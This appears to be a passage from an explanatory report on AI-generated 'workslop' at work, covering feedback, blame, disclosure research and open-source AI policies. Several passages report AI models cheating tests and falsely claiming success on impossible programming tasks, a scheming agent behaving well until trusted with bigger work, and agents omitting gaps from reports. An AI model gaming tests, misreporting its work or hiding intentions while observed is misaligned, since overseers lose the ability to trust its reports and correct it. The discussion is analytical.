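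Each of the director's four methods has a problem here. An agent trained to win approval may give a convincing explanation of an unsound result. People can redo a step only while they still understand the work. Independent answers are hard to get from agents with similar training. Developers are trying to avoid waiting to see whether the prediction comes true, whereas the director can recover from a bad contract, especially if she has negotiated a way out.

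### Computer-checked proofs as a test of the argument

This argument doesn't apply where a machine can check the work, as it can for some mathematical proofs. An internal version of GPT-5.5 helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some pattern is certain to appear. OpenAI reports that the proof was later verified in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It is one of many machine-checked proofs that AI has produced.

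The reasons that Bowkis and colleagues give for missed errors do not apply to Lean. It rejects any proof with an invalid step, even if the proof is persuasively written, very long or too difficult for most mathematicians to follow, or if the mistake is one that no human would make. Bowkis and colleagues mention convincing but false proofs among the errors of current models, and formal checking catches these.

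People must still confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether the theorem is interesting. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so an expert has far less to read. The second step of the argument therefore fails for the correctness of a formal proof, which can be checked against a clear criterion with little human judgement.

This is consistent with the paper, which uses proofs as an example of a task with clear criteria. It also means AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI can be trusted to assess its own safety. Researchers might prove a theorem about a simplified agent, but Lean can't check whether the real agent resembles it closely enough, so they would have to judge that themselves.

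The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with human researchers. People also make systematic mistakes on questions without clear answers. Bowkis and colleagues themselves give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to give up the idea. No one has measured whether AI research would contain more hidden errors than human research, so that claim remains a prediction.

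The evidence Bowkis and colleagues cite from current models concerns errors that people caught. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. Researchers could easily detect this because they knew no honest attempt could succeed. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch today, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

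Developers could release a new agent in stages, starting with work where a mistake does little harm. That would provide some of the feedback that is missing according to the fifth step, and it would probably expose careless errors in the safety assessment. It would help less against the danger the assessment is meant to rule out, because a scheming agent would have a reason to behave well until it was given more important work.

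## Sending the work back and setting rules that prevent it

When the director questions the manager about the Warsaw memo, she learns that nobody compared the three-year contract with a shorter one and that the sales forecast still relies on the survey of cafés and hotels. She can fix the memo herself or send it back, but either way she will want the next one to be better.

### Name what is missing

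She should tell the manager what the memo lacks without mentioning AI. The manager could deny using a chatbot, and she probably couldn't prove otherwise, but anyone can see that the memo lacks a comparison with a one-year contract. Naming the gap also tells the manager what to do next. De Fine Licht cites a 1996 review by the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi, which suggests that feedback works best when it points to specific improvements in the task and does not threaten the person.

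Her reply can be short, with the acceptance criteria attached:

> I can't decide on the Warsaw contract from this memo. It doesn't compare a three-year term with a one-year term or cover how we could leave early, and the sales forecast uses a survey of cafés instead of offices. Please fix these points and list any claim that nobody has checked. The criteria are attached. If you can't do this properly by Thursday, tell me today and I'll move the date.

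The last sentence is there because the manager may have turned to the chatbot to meet an impossible deadline.

LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, has a standard reply for changes that seem to break its AI policy. The reply asks the contributor to justify why the change is worth reviewing, and the policy suggests making the change smaller, simpler or more useful. However, the reply opens by mentioning tool-generated content, which could start an argument about who wrote the code.

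The manager might paste the director's reply into the chatbot and return a memo that appears to meet every criterion. If that happens, the director should stop exchanging documents and ask the manager to talk her through the decision.

### What a silent repair costs

De Fine Licht gives the example of a worker who saves 30 minutes by sending AI output almost unreviewed, which a colleague then spends an hour correcting. If the colleague says nothing, the sender has no reason to change. If this happens once a week for 48 weeks, the colleague loses 48 hours and the sender saves 24.

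Suppose she instead spends ten minutes on a reply, and the sender does the half-hour of work they skipped. The job now takes 40 minutes of their combined time instead of an hour, and the sender does most of it. But returning work for small faults can take more time than it saves. If a wrong exchange rate takes two minutes to correct and ten to explain, she should correct it and tell the sender she did.

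Receivers who say nothing may still think less of the sender, who can't correct that impression without hearing about the problem. In BetterUp's survey, about half of those who received workslop thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy.

Work is harder to send back when it comes from the boss. An employee can instead ask a question that reveals what's missing, such as "Which of these five priorities should I drop if we can't do them all?"

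### Who is responsible

De Fine Licht, a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, separates whether sending workslop was wrong from whether the sender deserves blame. On this account, sending workslop is wrong if the burden on other people is substantial, the sender could reasonably have prevented it, and it would not have arisen anyway. If the manager had no way to learn what a one-year contract would cost, a memo written without AI would have had the same gap, and AI would have added little to the harm.

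De Fine Licht also argues that a benefit to the sender doesn't cancel a harm to someone else, because the reason not to harm people is generally stronger than the reason to produce an equal benefit. The half-hour example doesn't test this principle, since the two workers lose time overall. The case is harder when a sender saves two hours and a colleague loses one. Many companies would accept that trade. De Fine Licht could accept it too if the team had agreed to exchange rough drafts, but not merely because the company gained an hour.

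De Fine Licht thinks that in rare cases a worker may even be obliged to send limited AI output, for example to avoid severe burnout when they can neither refuse the task nor ask for help. This would not excuse putting unverified AI text in a patient's notes or a court filing, because patients and clients have not agreed to bear the risk.

Blame depends on what each person controlled. Workers usually decide how carefully to check their output and how much correction to leave for others. Managers set workloads, deadlines and performance measures, and decide whether people get tasks they know enough about to check. The sender may take the blame for all of these decisions because the sender is easier to see. De Fine Licht calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from Elish and named after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

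The table condenses the responses that De Fine Licht recommends.

| Harm to others | Could the sender have avoided it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No | Change the working conditions, if anything |
| Minor | Yes | Guidance, or nothing |
| Substantial | No | Change the workload, deadlines or incentives |
| Substantial, in low-stakes work | Yes | Feedback, coaching, training or supervision |
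| Substantial, in high-stakes work | Yes | Formal sanctions possible |
| Substantial, deliberate and repeated for personal gain | Yes | Formal sanctions possible, whatever the stakes |

Before imposing a sanction, the organisation should establish that the sender had no good excuse and deal with its own part in the problem. The receiver often can't tell from the work which row of the scheme applies, but the director can at least ask the manager how much time there was to write the memo.

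Software developers have a simpler norm that holds the sender responsible for the code. Under LLVM's policy, the contributor is always the author and fully accountable, whatever tools they used. The project that develops the social network Mastodon calls the human contributor "the sole party responsible".

This fits open-source software better than an office, because a volunteer can usually wait until the change is ready, while an employee may have a boss who wants it tonight. The two views are still compatible if "responsible" means having to answer questions about the work and fix it. The manager owes the director a usable memo, even if the director caused part of the problem by asking for it in two hours.

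### Why people send it

Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, who popularised the word "workslop", now blame management for most of it. In *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (2026), they report that people who sent poor AI work mainly said they were overstretched. Of the employees they surveyed, 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. Some people then use AI mainly to show that they are complying, and their colleagues have to deal with the results. One executive vice-president, who was looking for another job, told the researchers that the company valued the quantity of AI use over its quality.

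People who felt competent with AI tools and in control of them were half as likely to create workslop. The preprint *Workslop* found that sending it was more common among people who had little say over their AI use, trusted AI highly, were encouraged by their organisation to use it, or did not feel safe admitting problems at work.

These are associations from surveys. People whose employers encourage AI probably use it more and so send more AI work, both good and bad, which could explain the link with encouragement. Robichaux is also chief executive of BetterUp, whose coaching business stands to gain from an explanation based on trust and management. Still, overwork and vague orders are plausible causes, and both are easier to investigate than the honesty of every sender.

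Shopify is the best-known company to tell all its staff to use AI. In an April 2025 memo, which Willison (2025) quotes, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, called using AI "a baseline expectation" and told staff to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more resources. The memo also added questions about AI use to performance reviews. In September 2026 Lütke complained on a podcast about "slop grenades", the unexamined emails and code that Shopify employees "toss at each other". He said AI should condense the points in an email instead of inflating it into a "big missive".

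Osmonbekov (2026), in *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work*, presents this as a change of position and compares it with Duolingo's. Duolingo announced in 2025 that it would judge employees on their AI use, but its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said in May 2026 that he had got carried away. He said that if Duolingo needed 1,000 stories for language learners, 20% might be "pure slop".

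Lütke's two statements are consistent, since the 2025 memo also called using AI well a skill that takes learning. An order to use AI doesn't always lower quality. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers doubled their merged changes under such an order, and the share of changes that were reversed did not rise. The company's target counted only changes it had accepted, while a performance review based on how often someone uses AI rewards them whether or not the output is good.

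### Compulsory disclosure

A company might require people to say when they have used AI. The trouble is that honesty has a price. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, puts the number of participants at more than 5,000 and gives three of the results:

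- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Readers who liked technology and thought AI accurate also lost trust, but less. Schilke and Reimann argue that trust falls because people still expect human effort in this kind of work, which makes using AI seem less legitimate.

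Trust fell even further when somebody else revealed the AI use. This gives people a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose that a sender loses 20 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed. A sender who hides the AI use then loses 30 × q points on average, where q is the probability of exposure, so hiding it loses less trust than disclosing whenever q is below two-thirds. Exposure may well be less likely than that, since a humanizer can hide AI text from even the best detectors. The company could punish concealment more severely, but it would then also punish some people whom a detector had wrongly flagged.

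In their University of Arizona article *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that the trust penalty for disclosing AI use might be smaller in a workplace that treats it as normal, but they don't know whether the penalty will fade with time. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that later research has found similar penalties for news but mixed effects in advertising, and notes that the samples were all American, Dutch or British. A Danish company therefore can't be sure its staff would react the same way.

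In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 open-source policies on AI contributions, most from very popular GitHub projects, and found that 48.8% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. The projects disagree about what to disclose. RustPython asks for the tool's name and version in the commit message, Requests tells contributors to remove tags that credit an AI tool as co-author, and the Linux kernel stopped asking for model names to avoid advertising them.

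*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review, though the policies may not have caused either. On curl's form, however, people soon stopped admitting AI use. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) surveyed developers and found that they wanted clearer guidelines, but that some felt disclosure was a burden when it brought no clear benefit.

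The director could know that AI helped with the memo and still know little about what anyone had checked. Some projects have moved towards asking about checks directly. One maintainer's note on a policy change reads "gate contributions on evidence, not permission", and another project began requiring proof that AI-assisted changes work. The director could ask everyone, whatever tools they use, to list what they have checked. Such a list might avoid the penalty for mentioning AI, but Schilke and Reimann's experiments don't settle whether it would.

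### Limits on volume

A cap on submissions protects reviewers without anyone having to work out who used AI. The coding project Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time, and PocketBase temporarily stopped accepting them from outsiders. Such caps make up only 3 of the 188 countermeasures against slop that Hora and colleagues recorded. Projects much more often said they would close poor pull requests with little or no review (91) or ban the people who sent them (39).

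*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) provides the case for restricting newcomers in particular. It estimated how many pull requests projects would have received in 2025 without AI, and the actual number was 6.8% higher. One-time contributors submitted 5.8% more pull requests than expected, and the share merged was 18% lower than expected. These estimates depend on the model of what would have happened without AI, so they can't establish that AI caused the whole difference.

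But projects draw their future maintainers from newcomers. According to LLVM's policy, maintainers used to review almost anything because sending a change was a sign that someone might stay. In *From Conversation to Contribution*, 80% of respondents said AI made them more comfortable about making a first contribution. A strict cap would turn some of these people away, and Hora and colleagues say its effect on legitimate contributors is unknown.

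The director could limit memos to two pages, which would save reading time and might force the manager to choose what matters. But the limit would not ensure that anyone had compared the contracts, since a chatbot can write two pages as easily as twenty.

### A named person who can defend the work

Of the 281 open-source policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI for code and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as testing the change, understanding it and answering questions. The written rules therefore contradict the popular opinion that open source is rejecting AI, although the researchers found policies for only 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects.

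LLVM's rule is especially clear. Contributors must read everything they submit before asking anyone else to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. A contribution should also "be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review it." The rule applies equally to human and AI work. A reviewer can test it by asking a question, whereas a disclosure rule depends on the sender's honesty.

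Requiring a named person to answer for the work is not enough, though. Lawyers sign their filings and answer to a court for them, yet some still cite invented cases. The rule works best if somebody questions the named person before relying on the work. It can also be unfair, because an employee who signs a report without enough time to check it takes the blame instead of whoever set the deadline. The director should therefore let the person who must defend a memo refuse to send it.

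None of these studies compares similar organisations with and without such a rule, so the case for it is mostly practical. The rule takes 15 minutes of questions for an important document and no time for a trivial one. Half of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked had changed since they were created, some to strengthen human accountability, so projects are still finding out what works.

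### "AI;DR" and work that deserves a reading

Some people now refuse to read AI text at all. In August 2026 an X user posted "AI;DR (AI; didn't read)", a play on "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and received more than 16,000 likes. Marie Boran reports in the column *The fight against AI workslop* (2026) that the start-up executive Rick Manelius has adopted AI;DR as a policy, despite being "about as pro-AI as you can be".

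Manelius objects to people who answer a question with unedited chatbot text, because he could have asked Claude himself. This is a good objection when someone wants a colleague's opinion. If the director asks the manager whether the distributor seems trustworthy, the director wants the manager's impressions from meeting the distributor, and a pasted answer leaves them out.

Work-shaped objects are a poor reason to reject everything made with AI. Boran notes that people with dyslexia, or those writing in a second or third language, may use AI to express what they already know. The Warsaw distributor might send an excellent repair plan in English that a chatbot has polished. Daniel Stenberg of curl, who had more reason than most to refuse AI bug reports, knew of more than a hundred good ones that led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Refusing all AI reports would have left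 those bugs in the program for longer.

Readers also misjudge who used AI. The database project DuckDB says it may hide comments "believed to be written by AI" without notice, a rule that could silence someone whose English merely sounds formal. Directus, another software project, lets people use AI to draft, refine or translate their messages. That seems fairer, as long as people mean what their messages say and can discuss them.

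Manelius objects to text that the sender has not bothered to review and edit, which is a much narrower category than AI text. The director could set a similar rule that she won't read anything the sender hasn't read. She can't see whether the manager has read a memo, but she can ask which page matters most before she opens it.

### A sender's checklist

Each item is a response to a failure in an earlier case.

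| Before sending | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Read all of it | Shopify employees sent emails and code that they had not examined, and colleagues had to review them |
| 2. Say what the reader must decide, and why | Breck's colleagues listed every change to the code but not the reason for making it |
| 3. Open every source that the conclusion depends on | The US health department cited real articles about other subjects in its teen pregnancy notices |
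| 4. Redo the important sums | Deloitte's report on merging universities understated a total by A$260 million |
| 5. Put unfinished and unchecked parts at the top | Greenblatt's AI agents left gaps out of their reports or mentioned them where a reader could miss them |
| 6. Explain the main step without the chatbot | An employee spent two months building a data system with AI and could not explain how it worked |
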